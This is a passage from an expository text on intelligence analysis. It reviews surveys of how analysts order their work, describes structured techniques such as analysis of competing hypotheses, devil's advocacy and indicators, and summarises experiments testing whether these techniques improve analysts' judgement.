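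Six activities can be ranked in 720 ways, so if everyone had answered at random, probably nobody would have given the correct order. The analysts clearly had some idea of the sequence. The 16 per cent who got the full order right also met a strict standard, because one swapped pair was enough to fail. In a simplified model where an analyst has a 70 per cent chance of putting each activity before the one that should follow it, and these five choices are independent, the chance of getting the whole sequence right is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. Analysts who usually get each step right could therefore produce almost the same result as the survey.

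Training in analytic thinking, years of experience and time spent working with others made no difference to how closely analysts followed the order. With 144 people, a simple test would detect a moderate correlation of 0.3 about 95 per cent of the time, but a weak one of 0.1 only about one time in five. The survey is therefore good evidence against a strong effect, but it could easily have missed a small one. The analysts' courses may also have taught something other than this order, in which case the result is little help in judging whether the training worked.

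### What 113 analysts said about deliberation and intuition

*Development and Content Validation of the Analysis Support Guide* (Dhami and Careless, 2021) also describes a survey in which 113 UK analysts rated how often they would use various strategies at each of the six stages. Trainers and managers had already labelled the strategies as deliberative or intuitive, but the analysts did not know this. Hiding the labels was sensible because most professionals would probably prefer to be seen as deliberative.

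The analysts reported using deliberative strategies significantly more often than intuitive ones when capturing requirements, processing data and communicating conclusions. There was no significant difference when they were planning, obtaining data or interpreting results. Their answers were again largely unrelated to experience, skill level, training in analytic thinking or time spent working with others.

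Confirmation bias can do the most damage in the stages that showed no difference. Analysts choose what to look for when they plan, where to look when they obtain data, and which explanation to accept when they interpret it. If an analyst goes to a favourite database out of habit and then accepts the first explanation that feels right, careful charting in between will not help much.

These findings don't show that analysts are careless at those stages. They reported using both kinds of strategy, and an experienced analyst may quickly and correctly recognise which source to try. The comparison between stages also depends on which strategies the researchers offered. If the intuitive options for planning sounded more reasonable than those for processing data, analysts would choose the intuitive options more often for planning, even if they were equally deliberate at both stages.

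Both surveys also rely on analysts knowing how they reason, and an analyst who had already settled on one conclusion may sincerely report weighing alternatives. Neither survey checked the answers against the analysts' actual work or measured whether their conclusions were correct.

### Is it wrong to depart from the order?

Dhami and Careless argue that skipping a stage makes work inconsistent and hard to audit, wastes effort and can leave the client's question unanswered. They also suggest that some analysts may collect and process data before planning, while others may rely on intuition instead of critical thinking, and that these habits can bias the result. Gustafson similarly argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that commanders need assessments that can withstand scrutiny, and that an analyst's intuition is a poor basis for them when events move quickly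 and an enemy is trying to deceive.

In the brigade example, an analyst who asks for photographs without first working out what evidence would distinguish an attack from flood relief may get a picture of a field hospital, which is almost equally likely under either hypothesis. Peirce's rule that the inquirer should choose a prediction before checking it also requires planning ahead. In the Ariane study, the analyst who decided "so it was mechanical" had drawn his conclusion before working out what else he should expect to find.

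Departures from the order are also arguably a normal part of abduction. Abduction begins with a surprising observation, so an analyst often has to look at some data before forming a hypothesis to test. In the interviews by Wong and Kodagoda, analysts described moving back and forth between explaining and testing. Early interpretation can even improve the processing. An analyst who suspects flood relief will think of plotting the brigade's past departures against river levels, but before interpreting anything would have no reason to choose that chart over others.

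Dhami and Careless's model lets analysts loop back to an earlier stage, and they expect complex problems to require it. But a ranking can list each activity only once. Analysts who would make a first guess, process the data and then interpret it properly have to put "interpret" in one place. If they put it early, their ranking looks the same as that of someone who would guess and never check. However, the scenario was brief, and Dhami and Careless expect analysts to go through the stages in order on simple problems, so loops probably do not explain all of the departures.

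One sequence may not suit every job. The National Academies note that American analysts' tasks and roles vary with their agencies' missions. For *Analytic Tradecraft in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Borek (2017) interviewed seven American analysts and found that official standards do not cover everything they do. The Canadian participants wanted more standardisation but warned that "one size fits all" would not work.

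Separating the order in which analysts think from the record they leave makes the two readings easier to reconcile. Someone checking the work needs to know which hypotheses the analyst considered, when each one came up and what evidence counted against it. An analyst who starts with a hunch can still record all of that. The Canadian groups wanted "audit trails" linking evidence to conclusions, which would meet much of the concern about transparency without requiring everyone to think in the same order. The entries would need dates, because an analyst who writes the trail afterwards can easily make a lucky guess look like a planned test.

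Delaying planning until after a first look at the data is therefore easy to defend, but skipping it altogether is not. An early interpretation is useful as a hypothesis to test, but harmful if the analyst accepts it untested. Researchers could find out which is more common by giving analysts a problem with a known solution and recording when each hypothesis appears and what the analyst does next. They could also compare the accuracy of analysts who follow the six stages with that of analysts who do not.

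## How analysts test a conclusion

Intelligence agencies teach structured analytic techniques to help analysts find out whether a hunch is wrong. These are written step-by-step procedures that make an analyst's reasoning visible and open to challenge. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) presents them as a way to deal with complex events, incomplete information and the limits of the human mind. It describes 12 techniques, and other guides add many more.

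### Checking premises and the links between them

Analysts use a key assumptions check to look for false premises in a deduction. *Key Assumptions Check*, a summary of the technique, defines a key assumption as a hypothesis that analysts have accepted as true and built an assessment on, often without realising it. The analysts write their current conclusion where everyone can see it and list every premise it relies on, including unstated ones. They ask why each premise must be true, then cut the list to those essential to the conclusion and consider what would show that one of them was false.

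Suppose an analyst reads a report that the brigade's soldiers are still taking leave, and concludes that the brigade is not preparing to attack. This conclusion needs at least two more premises: that the report is recent, and that this army would cancel leave before an attack.

Checking assumptions is most useful at the start of a project, before much depends on them. But analysts can list only the assumptions they notice, and one such as "armies cancel leave" may seem too obvious to write down. A colleague who works on a different country may be more likely to ask about it.

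Argument mapping puts the same material into a diagram, with the conclusion at the top, the reasons below it and the objections next to the claims they challenge. It can check any of the three forms of inference, because the analyst can ask at each line whether one claim supports the next, and how strongly. In the brigade example, the analyst would join "soldiers are still taking leave" to "this army cancels leave before attacking", since neither counts against an attack without the other. The analyst would then place an objection next to the second premise, that the army may want surprise. A map this small takes a few minutes, but mapping a whole assessment can take far longer.

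### The eight steps of ACH

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) checks inference to the best explanation. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, explains that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right and see whether the evidence supports it. If it does, they stop. The trouble is that much of the same evidence may support other answers too. Heuer developed ACH at the CIA to make analysts compare all the hypotheses at once, in eight steps:

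1. List the hypotheses. Analysts with different backgrounds suggest every possibility before they judge any of them. They should drop a hypothesis only if there is evidence against it, not because there is none for it. Heuer thinks more than seven may be unmanageable.
2. List the evidence and arguments, including the analyst's own assumptions. For each hypothesis, the analyst asks what should be visible if it were true, and records anything that is missing.
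3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst takes one item of evidence at a time and marks whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Refine the table by rewording, adding or merging hypotheses. The analyst also removes evidence that does not help to choose between them, but keeps a separate record of it.
5. Work down the columns and try to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
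6. Ask how the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong, misleading or open to another reading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the favourite, and explain why the others seem weaker.
8. Name future events that would show that the situation is developing differently.

Heuer considers the third step perhaps the most important and the one people are most likely to misunderstand, because they naturally examine one hypothesis at a time. The table below applies this step to the brigade. A plus marks evidence consistent with the hypothesis, and a minus marks evidence against it.

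| Evidence | H1: exercise | H2: attack | H3: flood relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brigade left at night | + | + | + |
| It has set up a field hospital | − | + | + |
| The army has not cancelled leave | + | − | + |
| Nobody announced an exercise | − | + | + |
| The column is heading away from the flooded district | + | + | − |
| **Evidence against** | **2** | **1** | **1** |

The table helps the analyst spot evidence that doesn't help choose between the hypotheses, such as the night departure in the first row. The departure originally alarmed the client, but it fits all three hypotheses, so it is not diagnostic and the analyst can remove it. Heuer compares such evidence to a high temperature, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has.

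The table also shows the analyst what to recheck. If the report about leave is wrong, nothing in the table counts against an attack, and it alone ranks first. If the hospital consists of dummy tents, all three hypotheses tie. UFMCS's *RT Handbook v6*, a manual from the US Army's school for "red teams", which challenge their own side's thinking, suggests four checks for deception: whether the opponent has the motive, opportunity and means to deceive, whether it has done so before, whether it could manipulate the sources, and what the evidence reveals.

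### Why count the evidence against?

Heuer's reason for counting inconsistent evidence comes from deduction. A single inconsistent item may be enough to reject a hypothesis, but no amount of consistent evidence can prove one, because the same evidence may also fit another hypothesis. He also wants to guard against confirmation bias, since anyone can make a long list of facts that fit a reasonable hypothesis.

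The logical reason for trying to refute hypotheses is weaker than it looks, because hardly anything in the table strictly rules one out. When evidence only makes a hypothesis less likely, refuting it also helps confirm its rivals. For example, evidence against the hypothesis of an exercise supports the other explanations. The practical reason still holds, because an analyst who has to look for minuses won't look only for support.

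UFMCS loosens the rule by telling analysts to count consistent evidence as well as inconsistent evidence. That may let a favoured hypothesis win just because someone spent longer collecting facts that fit it.

Heuer's distinction between an unproven hypothesis and a disproved one is more useful. In 1998, American intelligence agencies reported no indication that India would test nuclear weapons in the near term, and India then tested them. Heuer argues that analysts using ACH would certainly have listed the hypothesis that India was preparing a test and hiding it. They would then have had to ask whether they could expect to see the preparations. That question is worth asking before reporting that there is no evidence of something. But Heuer was writing after the tests, when the hypothesis was obvious, so his certainty that analysts would have listed it is harder to accept.

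### What the count leaves out

The analyst originally gave an attack a probability of 5 per cent and an exercise 70 per cent, but in the table the attack ties for first place and the exercise comes last. The count leaves out these starting probabilities, so a hypothesis that was far-fetched before the evidence arrived is scored the same way as one that was nearly certain.

Heuer allows assumptions about an opponent's normal behaviour as evidence, so the analyst could add a row for the brigade's record, which is mostly exercises. That row would count against both an attack and flood relief. All three hypotheses would then have two minuses, and the client would learn nothing about which was more likely.

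The minuses also differ in strength. A column on its way to help flood victims might first drive in the opposite direction to collect boats, so its route may be weak evidence against flood relief. If this army has cancelled leave before every attack in its history, normal leave is much stronger evidence against an attack, yet both items get one minus. In an invented example about whether Iraq would retaliate for an American bombing in 1993, Heuer gave one especially strong item a double minus. Double minuses help a little, but he acknowledges that counting minuses produces only a rough ranking.

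Reports that share a source can change even that ranking. Suppose two newspapers and an informant report that soldiers are on leave, and all three heard it from the same army spokesman. An analyst who gives each report its own row will count three minuses against an attack, leaving flood relief alone in first place. If the spokesman lied, all three reports are false. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) warns about circular reporting, in which one claim arrives through several channels and so seems to be confirmed. It also recommends judging information separately from its source, because an excellent source may pass on something third- or fourth-hand.

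The philosopher Tim van Gelder, who favours mapping hypotheses and arguments instead, objected that an item of evidence is consistent or inconsistent with a hypothesis only in combination with other premises. Normal leave counts against an attack only if this army cancels leave before attacking. If the analyst gives that premise its own row, it fits an exercise, an attack and flood relief equally well, because it describes the army's habits and not what the brigade is doing tonight. Under the rule in step 4, the analyst should then delete it, even though the minus in the row for normal leave depends on it. A careful analyst might restore the premise in step 6, when questioning the critical evidence, but an argument map would have shown it from the start.

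The worst omission from the table is a column for another explanation. Nothing in the table counts against the possibility that the brigade left because its own barracks had flooded. In that case, it would have left at once, even at night, and driven away from the water. It might have put up a hospital because its sick bay was under water. The army would have had no reason to cancel leave or announce an exercise.

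Every hypothesis in the original table has at least one minus, which hints that the true one may be missing. It is only a hint, because reports often contain errors and even the true hypothesis may have some evidence against it. Heuer knew that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, so his first step calls for a varied group to suggest hypotheses. In the other seven steps, analysts mostly evaluate those suggestions.

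### A way to think or a way to calculate?

Defenders of ACH reply that critics of the count misunderstand the table's purpose, which is to structure the analyst's thinking. Heuer wrote, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." On this view, an analyst who sees an attack tied for first place should remember how unlikely it was and say so. The procedure is still useful, they say, because it made the analyst consider an attack and left a record that colleagues can dispute row by row. A colleague who thinks the hospital is normal on an exercise can argue about that cell instead of the whole assessment.

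This reply answers the charge that ACH gives wrong probabilities, because the table doesn't calculate any. But it doesn't explain how the analyst should combine the evidence, which is the difficult part. Heuer also says that if analysts disagree with the table, they must have left out something that influences them and should add it. This may reveal a good reason for the disagreement, but it also lets an analyst who is determined to believe the exercise hypothesis keep adding rows until the table supports it.

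Bayesian variants of ACH turn the table into a calculation. The main step, which Heuer suggested, is to replace each plus or minus with the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true. The analyst then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying down each column. The numbers below are invented. The night departure is left out because it is equally likely under every hypothesis and so would not affect the result.

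| | H1: exercise | H2: attack | H3: flood relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Chance of a field hospital | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Chance of normal leave | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Chance of no announcement | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of heading away from the flooded district | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Final probability** | **0.64** | **0.16** | **0.20** |

The exercise hypothesis had the most minuses, but it is now the most probable explanation by a wide margin because its starting probability was high. If the analyst had treated all three hypotheses as equally likely at the start, the same evidence would have put the probability of an attack at 65 per cent. Even with the original starting values, the probability of an attack has roughly tripled.

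The reliability of these figures depends on the guesses used to calculate them. If this army announces nine exercises in ten, the chance of no announcement during an exercise is 0.1 instead of 0.3. The probability of an exercise then falls to 38 per cent, and that of an attack rises to 28 per cent. An analyst who uses plain ACH still makes such guesses without stating them, because giving a missing announcement a minus also requires a view about how often the army announces its exercises.

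Multiplying down a column assumes that, once the hypothesis is fixed, one item of evidence does not make another more likely. Three reports from the same spokesman would break that assumption. Marco Valtorta and colleagues proposed extending ACH with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of which facts depend on which others, with probabilities attached. The analyst can connect all three reports to the spokesman, so that doubts about him weaken all of them. Simon Pope and Audun Jøsang used subjective logic, in which the analyst divides each judgement among belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The analyst can then distinguish evenly balanced evidence from scarce evidence.

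The more elaborate versions of the hypothesis matrix require more judgements, and analysts who have only an hour may fill in the numbers carelessly. These versions also don't supply hypotheses that the analysts left out, so an office still needs someone who is willing to question the list of hypotheses.

### Devil's advocacy

In devil's advocacy, an office assigns one person to build the best possible case against a conclusion that everybody else accepts. The technique reopens a settled inference to the best explanation and is meant to counter confirmation bias.

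Under the procedure in the UFMCS manual, the advocate states the opposite of the accepted conclusion and tries to prove it. The advocate first rereads the original evidence, especially anything the others ignored, and then searches for new evidence. The advocate also attacks the reasons for the original conclusion and the assumptions behind them. If the office believes that the brigade is on an exercise, the advocate must argue that it isn't. This leaves open what the brigade is doing instead, so a lazy advocate may just repeat the case for an attack where a good one may suggest the flooded barracks.

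American officials argued about devil's advocacy for years after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. Two days before the war began, an official American warning report called major fighting unlikely and mentioned that Egypt was holding exercises. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) recounts that the CIA's director, William Colby, wanted the analytic process to include an automatic challenge to the consensus. His staff spent most of 1974 studying how to provide one.

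Many of the managers they interviewed objected. Some said that advocates drift towards extreme positions, partly because everyone knows they are playing a role. Another asked what the agencies should do with an advocate's case they had no reason to think was right, other than ask policy makers to worry about it. George Carver, a senior official, admitted that majorities are sometimes wrong but thought it rash to assume that they always are. Early in 1975, Colby's staff suggested a compromise: a senior officer would act as advocate only when a paper was unusually important or controversial, or when a mistake would have serious consequences. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on it.

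*Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*, the standard handbook by Heuer and Randolph Pherson, included devil's advocacy in its second edition. The third edition (2021) covers 66 techniques, nine of them new, but drops devil's advocacy. The reason is not established. Two possible explanations, both untested abductions, are the managers' complaint about role-playing and research on dissent. In an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), a devil's advocate had less effect than a genuine dissenter, even when the group knew that the advocate believed the case.

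A dissenter, who disagrees freely, is more likely to do so when the conclusion is weak, so the disagreement itself is evidence. An appointed advocate will object whether the conclusion is weak or strong, so the fact of the objection is no more diagnostic than the night departure, and colleagues can learn only from its content. They may find it easy to dismiss that too if they think the advocate is just doing a job.

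Dutch military intelligence still uses the technique. Claver's *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch Military Intelligence* describes a post that has existed since 2008 and reports directly to the service's director. The advocate first criticised intelligence reports and now also reviews the service's methods and working processes. This is closer to permanent quality control than to one person playing a part in a meeting, so the complaint about artificial dissent may apply to it less.

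### Indicators

These techniques examine a conclusion using what the analyst knows now. Analysts can also test it later by using indicators, which are observable events they expect to see if a particular hypothesis is true. Indicators check the deduction from a hypothesis to its consequences, and then the induction from what actually happens. UFMCS tells analysts to write a separate list for each hypothesis and review the lists regularly. Colleagues who disagree about the brigade may still agree on what would settle the matter, which makes the argument less personal.

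For an attack, the list might include ammunition lorries, fuel stores near the border and the sudden cancellation of soldiers' leave. For flood relief, it might include boats, water tanks and requests for maps of the flooded villages. If the brigade is on an exercise, it should fire at a training range and go home within a week or two. Heuer points out that analysts who have said in advance what would change their minds will find it harder to dismiss that event when it happens.

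The indicator lists need some of the same care as an ACH table. UFMCS suggests picking the most likely hypothesis by counting the indicators that have changed, which again gives weak and strong evidence equal weight. It also favors the hypothesis with the longest list. An event that appears on two lists, as a field hospital might, adds a point to each but doesn't help the analyst choose between the two hypotheses.

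An opponent may also guess what is on the list. UFMCS warns that well-developed indicators can mislead analysts if they rest partly on information that the opponent fabricated. Analysts can note how easily someone could hide or fake each indicator, as Heuer suggests for items in the ACH table. An army can easily load a few boats onto lorries for the cameras. Moving a brigade's ammunition to the border unnoticed is much harder, so analysts learn more from seeing no such movement, provided that collectors have actually been watching the road.

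## Experiments on whether structured methods improve reasoning

Agencies adopted ACH and most other structured techniques because the techniques looked sensible and some structure seemed better than none. To find out whether a technique works, researchers need to assign it to analysts at random. Otherwise the most careful analysts may be the ones who choose to use it, and they might have reached better conclusions without it.

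Some researchers measured accuracy (whether the conclusion was right), others measured coherence (whether a person's judgements fit together), and others had judges score the quality of the reasoning. Judgements are incoherent when, for example, only one explanation can be true but an analyst gives an exercise a 70 per cent chance and an attack a 60 per cent chance. These add up to more than 100 per cent, so they are incoherent regardless of what the brigade is doing.

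### Early trials of ACH

In the early 2000s, Peter Pirolli of the Palo Alto Research Center led a project for the US Office of Naval Research that turned ACH into software. In *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence*, Pirolli (2006) concluded that ACH could help to "mitigate confirmation bias", but the trials behind this conclusion only partly support it.

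*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004), from the US research organisation MITRE, reports the most relevant experiment, which tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) done on paper. Participants received the evidence in stages, so they could form an opinion before they saw evidence for a different hypothesis. The researchers checked whether people who were confident in their first hypothesis tended to read later evidence as supporting it. ACH reduced this tendency only in people with no professional experience of analysis. The experienced participants had shown less bias to begin with, so there was less for ACH to correct. ACH did not make participants more willing to change their minds.

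Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, point out that this experiment had only 24 participants split among four conditions, about six in each. Some of the participants meant to work without ACH already knew the technique and may have used it.

Pirolli's team tried its ACH software in a class at the Naval Postgraduate School. Students who used it considered no more evidence and generated no more hypotheses than students who did ACH by hand. Both groups used ACH, so the comparison cannot show whether either method is better than working without ACH. In an unpublished study at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, analysts worked on cases with and without the software. They found it easy to learn and thought it would make their work more thorough, but this was only their opinion.

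The project also produced CACHE, a version for groups. In *The CACHE study*, Convertino, Billman and colleagues (2008) tested it on nine groups of three students. The early evidence favoured one hypothesis, and the later evidence offset that advantage. Groups whose members started with the same view remained more biased than groups with mixed views, but the mixed groups did no better than people working alone. Pirolli suspected that the effort of working together had cancelled out any further benefit. Every group used ACH, so the study is evidence about who should work together, not about whether ACH works.

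Two other small experiments compared ACH with alternatives. Kretz and colleagues had 27 junior engineers use either ACH or one of two other techniques, and those using ACH did not consistently generate more hypotheses or choose better-supported ones. Murukannaiah and colleagues trained 20 students to use either ACH or a version with added prompts for the premises behind each conclusion and critical questions about them. According to Dhami and colleagues, the students with the extra prompts stated their assumptions more explicitly, and their reasoning was easier to repeat. This fits van Gelder's objection that ACH hides premises, but it does not show that the students' conclusions were more often correct.

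### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Dhami and colleagues ran the first of these trials to use a reasonably large group of working analysts. They randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation to two groups of 25. Most of the analysts were new to the job, with an average of 14 months' experience. One group had a half-day course in ACH and then used it on a problem. The other worked on the same problem however they liked and took the course afterwards.

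In the problem, a government had captured a man at random in an invented region. Four tribes lived there: the Acanda (5 per cent of the population), the Bango (20 per cent), the Conda (30 per cent) and the Dengo (45 per cent). The analysts had 12 facts about the man, such as that he used social media and did not practise a religion. He had been given a truth serum, so he could not have lied. The analysts also knew what percentage of each tribe had each characteristic.

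This problem has a correct answer. If the 12 facts are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives a 46 per cent chance that the man is Conda, 31 per cent Dengo, 15 per cent Bango and 8 per cent Acanda. Dividing each probability by the tribe's share of the population shows that, if all four tribes were the same size, Acanda and Conda would be about equally likely, at roughly a third each. An analyst who ignores the population figures therefore has little reason to prefer Conda to Acanda, although Conda is nearly six times as probable.

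| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all 12 facts | 92% | 68% |
| Considered how diagnostic the facts were | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% |
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |

For the second group, the percentages in the last two rows include only the 16 of 25 analysts who left enough working for the researchers to compare with their conclusions.

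ACH made the analysts more thorough in several ways but hardly affected how many got the right answer. An analyst who guessed would have been right a quarter of the time. ACH also made it harder to rank the tribes. Of the analysts who used it, 80 per cent gave at least two tribes the same rank, compared with 19 per cent of the others whose rankings the researchers could assess. Dhami and colleagues think this happened partly because ACH loses information by reducing exact percentages to a five-point scale.

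Just five of the 25 trained analysts followed Heuer's rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Of the 25 untrained analysts, 14 drew an ACH-style table without being told to. The trial therefore compared ACH as analysts really use it with an often similar method, which would tend to shrink any difference between the groups.

The same analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) describe the ACH group's answers as less coherent and marginally less accurate. The four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but on average they came to 177 per cent with ACH and 154 per cent without. The average error for each tribe was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without. These two averages were 0.43 standard deviations apart, a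 measure of effect size known as *d*. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Neither difference was statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in error ran from 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against it. The trial is therefore good evidence that ACH had no large benefit on this problem, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

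The ACH group did much better in one respect, judging how useful each fact was. The researchers compared every analyst's ratings of usefulness with a mathematical measure of how much each fact helped to identify the tribe. The average correlation was 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without, a very large effect (*d* = 1.59). Yet the ACH users' probabilities were still no more accurate, possibly because so few of them combined the facts with the sizes of the tribes.

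Simple arithmetic improved the answers more than ACH did. If an analyst gives the tribes 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, the total is 120, and taking 5 points off each brings it to 100. Correcting everyone's answers this way cut the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9. Part of the gain from averaging was mechanical, since averaging random numbers also reduced the error. But averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random numbers did not.

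Defenders of ACH could object that the problem left little room for the technique to help, because the analysts already had all four hypotheses and all the evidence, and none of them started out favouring a tribe. Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems are less clear, and that they see no reason why ACH should help with those if it does not help with an easy one. Their reply is only partly convincing, because a table could be a poor way to calculate a probability but still remind an analyst to consider the possibility of an attack.

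### Uncertain evidence and early opinions

Karvetski and Mandel tried to make the evidence more like what analysts normally see. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online, most of them presumably not analysts, and asked whether each of six graffiti suspects was a gang member or a street artist. For each suspect, participants saw a police background check that rated one answer as "likely" or "highly likely". They then saw the opinions of two informants, each rated for the informant's reliability and the information's credibility. About half the participants used ACH, and the others used no particular technique.

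Phrases such as "likely" have no exact value, so the researchers could not measure accuracy. They asked each participant beforehand what probability the phrases and ratings meant to them, then used these values to work out what that person should have concluded by Bayes' rule. By this standard, the ACH users did no better than the others. Both groups stayed too close to 50 per cent, and both gave the two answers probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent.

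The six cases were three mirror-image pairs. If the evidence in one case pointed to a gang member, the same evidence in its twin pointed to a street artist, so the two probabilities should have swapped. They were off by an average of 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without it. The difference is small (*d* = 0.20) and just missed statistical significance. Still, structured techniques are often recommended as a way to make judgements more consistent, and these results don't support that claim.

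The ratings in the ACH tables help to explain the problem. Some informants' claims were only "possibly true", and nobody could judge how reliable the informants were. A participant who thinks such a claim is as likely to be false as true should give it no weight. But these claims had about 32 per cent of the influence of a claim that was certain to be true, so three of them could almost cancel it out. The researchers did not collect these ratings from the group that did not use ACH, so the mistake may be just as common without it.

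Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment they ran with Irwin, in which people playing the role of analysts estimated probabilities before and after using ACH. Their judgements were less coherent afterwards, and they were not significantly more or less accurate than a control group's. When two clues always occurred together, so that the second added nothing, the ACH users tended to count both. They did this more when the duplication was more obvious. An analyst who gives a separate row to each of three reports from the same army spokesman is making the same mistake.

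Martha Whitesmith tested the main claim for ACH, that it reduces confirmation bias. She used the version that the UK's Cabinet Office teaches to British analysts, with a scenario based on the intelligence about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. ACH did not significantly reduce the share of participants who showed confirmation bias or the share who were influenced by the order in which they received the information. The possibility that someone was lying had the most effect on whether participants thought a report was credible. Whitesmith's groups were fairly small, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

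*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) summarises a larger trial by Maegherman and colleagues with 191 law students. The students read about a suspect who seemed guilty and then chose what further evidence to collect. One group had learned ACH, while the other had only received information about cognitive bias. Both groups mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect, and both thought guilt less likely once they had the answers. Only about a third of the ACH group used the table. Because the comparison group had also received some help, the trial shows that ACH was no better than a warning about bias, which takes much less time to give.

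Mandel, who worked on three of these experiments, concludes that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgement and may harm it, although parts of it might be useful. He advises intelligence organisations not to require analysts to learn or use it. This is reasonable advice, since an organisation should have evidence that a slow procedure works before making it compulsory. The evidence that ACH does harm is weaker, because it rests mainly on coherence and on differences that were often too small to be statistically significant.

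### Supporting evidence, contrary evidence or both

All of these trials test whether ACH corrects a bias, but analysts might not have that bias. Dhami and colleagues designed a set of short problems to find out. Each problem has two hypotheses, A and B, and 12 items of evidence, each already marked as supporting, counting against or not applying to each hypothesis. The researchers set the numbers of each kind so that people who use the evidence differently will choose different hypotheses. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

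| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, hypothesis A | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Problem 1, hypothesis B | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Problem 2, hypothesis A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Problem 2, hypothesis B | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Someone who looks only at supporting evidence will choose A in the first problem, where seven items support A and only five support B, and will choose B in the second. Someone who follows Heuer's rule and looks only at contrary evidence will choose B and then A. Someone who weighs both kinds will choose B each time. The researchers can therefore infer from these choices how people used the evidence, without relying on what people say about their own thinking.

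Another pair of problems tested whether people pay attention to the credibility of the evidence. The credibility ratings differed between the two so that a person who took them into account would switch from A to B.

Dhami and colleagues gave the problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets on the first day of a course. Of these, 66 per cent weighed both kinds of evidence, 19 per cent relied only on supporting evidence and 15 per cent relied only on contrary evidence. Nobody chose A both times. That pattern matches none of the three strategies, and a quarter of people would have produced it by guessing. About 83 per cent of participants also responded to the change in credibility, including 98 per cent of those who weighed both kinds of evidence but only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence alone, which is what ACH requires. That last group contained just nine people,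 so its figure is very rough.

The Dutch results suggest that most analysts can weigh evidence sensibly when it is laid out for them. But this was a narrow test of confirmation bias. The participants had no attachment to either hypothesis, and someone else had already decided which hypothesis each item of evidence supported, so they had no chance to neglect looking for contrary evidence or to explain it away.

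In an experiment by Kerstholt and Eikelboom (2007), the investigating team's existing hypothesis swayed crime analysts. This is a serious problem when police bring in an analyst to take a fresh look at a case. One precaution is to let the analyst read the evidence before hearing what the detectives think.

The researchers also used the first problem to test the layout of the ACH table. They randomly gave 161 staff and students at a British university one of three versions: the usual table with hypotheses across the top, a table with hypotheses down the side, or a paragraph about each hypothesis. The share who relied only on supporting evidence was 62 per cent with the usual table, 39 per cent with hypotheses down the side and 67 per cent with the paragraphs. The layout did not affect how many people noticed the change in credibility.

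This result raises doubts about Heuer's advice that analysts take one item of evidence at a time. The turned table makes it easier to read everything about one hypothesis in a single line, which is close to what he warned against. Dhami and colleagues suggest that this layout strains memory less and that people read across more easily than down. But their participants read tables that somebody else had filled in. Heuer's advice is about filling one in, so it may still be sound for that task. The result also comes from a single problem with two hypotheses, and another team should repeat it before agencies redesign their forms.

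Results differed more between the two groups of people than between the layouts. With the usual table, 62 per cent of the students and staff relied on supporting evidence, compared with 19 per cent of the Dutch participants. The Dutch group was older and mostly male, while the British group was young and mostly female. The Dutch also averaged 2.3, against 0.5 for the British, on a three-question test of whether people resist a tempting wrong answer. People were not randomly assigned to be analysts, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Whatever the cause, it is risky to assume that a technique that helps students will help analysts, who may not have the fault it corrects. The MITRE researchers had found much the same in 2004.

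### Flexible techniques and shared platforms

Heuer thought accuracy was the wrong test of a technique and preferred to judge it by the quality of the analysis. In a 2009 lecture he argued that an assessment can only reflect what is known at the time, and that it is hard to say whether a single probability was correct. The two most favourable experiments measured the quality of the analysis, although neither set out to test ACH itself.

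In *Flexible versus structured support for reasoning* (2021), Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues compared how well American graduates recruited online reasoned about a case in a web application. Some had no help, some followed a typical structured technique with its steps in a fixed order, and some used a flexible technique called TRACE. The researchers scored the participants' reasoning with a detailed guide, and the TRACE group reasoned better than either of the other groups.

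This fits the earlier interviews and surveys, in which few analysts kept to a textbook order. A technique that lets people return to an earlier step when they learn something new may hinder them less. However, the researchers who designed TRACE also ran the experiment, and the fixed-order technique was their own example of the type. A better fixed-order technique might have produced better results. The participants were also not analysts, so the comparison should be repeated with people who already have their own working habits.

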